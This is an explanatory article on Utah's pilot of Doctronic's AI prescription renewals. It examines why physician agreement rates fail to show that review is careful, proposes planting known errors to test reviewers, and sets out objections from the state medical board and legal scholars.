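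Both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, or roughly 2% if they reviewed about 600. The reviewers were clearly not approving everything, but the 13 include only the problems they noticed. Doctronic has reported no adverse events. In the analyses of disagreements that it had given the state by about the three-month mark, no case was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

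### Why agreement does not show that review works

A reviewer can agree with the AI because the renewal is sound or because they didn't check it properly. Automation bias makes the second a real concern when most recommendations are good. The table shows three invented situations, each with 1,000 recommended renewals. The inattentive reviewer queries about 9% of them, roughly at random.

| Invented example | Bad renewals | Bad ones queried | Good ones queried | Agreement | Bad ones approved |
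|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair system, careful reviewer | 50 | 45 | 45 | 91% | 5 |
| Fair system, inattentive reviewer | 50 | 4 | 86 | 91% | 46 |
| Excellent system, inattentive reviewer | 5 | 0 | 90 | 91% | 5 |

Agreement is 91% in every case, but with the fair system, the inattentive reviewer approves nine times as many bad renewals as the careful reviewer. With the excellent system, an inattentive reviewer does little harm. But a state that took the 91% as proof of careful review would be unprotected if an update made the system worse.

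Utah's second review would make the comparison even more misleading, because the share of renewals approved by at least one physician would be higher when the first reviewer was inattentive. Suppose a perfect second physician examines every queried renewal from the fair system. If the first reviewer was careful, the second physician approves the 45 good ones, and the share rises to 95.5%. If the first reviewer was inattentive, the second physician approves 86, and the share rises to 99.6%.

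The same doubt applies to the referrals that physicians considered too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of those cases. This would spare patients needless delay if the physicians judged the cases carefully, but if they were simply inclined to approve, it would build their carelessness into the system.

### Planting errors in the queue

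Utah could measure the reviewers' attention by adding requests with known errors to their queue. Outside physicians would invent patients whose renewals the AI appears to recommend, and each case would contain a mistake the physicians agree is serious. A patient on apixaban, which prevents blood clots, might mention black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. Another might have started a medicine that interacts with the one being renewed. The physicians would also add sound renewals that look similar. Reviewers would know that some requests are tests, but not which ones, and the software would stop every test prescription before it reached a pharmacy.

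The state would then have separate figures for how often reviewers query bad renewals and how often they query good ones. Fifty planted errors would be enough to tell the first two rows of the table apart. If reviewers caught 45, their true catch rate would probably be between 79% and 96%, and if they caught four, between 3% and 19%.

The test errors would have to be rare, because reviewers who keep finding them will look harder than usual. That is difficult in Utah, where 50 test errors would stand out among fewer than 600 renewals. The state could spread them over a longer period or start with fewer, which would still expose a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

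Some planted errors should be visible only in a full health record, for example when a hospital letter has halved the dose. If reviewers caught the black stools but missed the letter, they would need better information rather than reminders to concentrate.

The test could also provide the comparison missing from the insulin trials. Reviewers would see the AI's reasons for a random half of the requests and only the patient's answers for the rest.

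The state has begun its own review of Doctronic's results with ten volunteer clinicians. This is a useful check on the company's physicians, especially if the volunteers judge each case before seeing what the AI and the first reviewer decided. The volunteers could still miss problems if the AI didn't collect the information needed to spot them.

### What doctors and legal scholars object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, partly so that the doctor can adjust the dose, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

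The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Utah Department of Commerce officials said the pilot was already operating safely because medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and a physician was approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine how often physicians agreed with the AI.

This reply depends on the physicians' review being effective, which can't be established from agreement rates. It also applies only to the first phase, while the board objected to a plan that would eventually remove that review from most renewals. The state's stronger argument is that it can stop or change the pilot at any time and that Doctronic must demonstrate safety before moving to the next phase. How well that protects patients depends on what counts as demonstrating safety.

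The state did tighten some of the terms. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring blood tests and physician visits for several others. The list had been described as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but these proposals treat some of the listed drugs as needing it. Nonalgorithmic gives two further examples, the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan.

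In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, Jaiswal, Celi and colleagues reported finding nothing in public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, according to Nonalgorithmic. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They also objected that responsibility for a bad renewal is spread among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages. The state's memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals.

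Other legal scholars doubt that Utah can authorise the pilot. Sara Gerke wrote about it with I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, she argues that federal law requires a licensed practitioner to authorise a refill and that a state waiver can't change this. She also notes that the FDA does not appear to have reviewed the tool as a medical device, and she considers it dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought FDA permission. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, has responded that the state handles matters within its own authority and leaves federal questions to the FDA.

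*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published by *JAMA Health Forum*, is more favorable than some other legal assessments. It calls the pilot a measured step and its safeguards meaningful, citing the physicians' review of the first 250 patients and the automatic referral of difficult cases. Both are reasonable precautions for a trial, but the review's value depends on how attentive the physicians are.

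Utah approved a second renewal service, August AI, in October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that this service also may not change doses, and that licensed prescribers will at first check renewals before patients receive them, but in later phases only afterwards. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the terms include better access to health records and third-party evaluation. An outside evaluator could add requests with deliberate errors to the queue without the reviewers' employer knowing which ones were tests.
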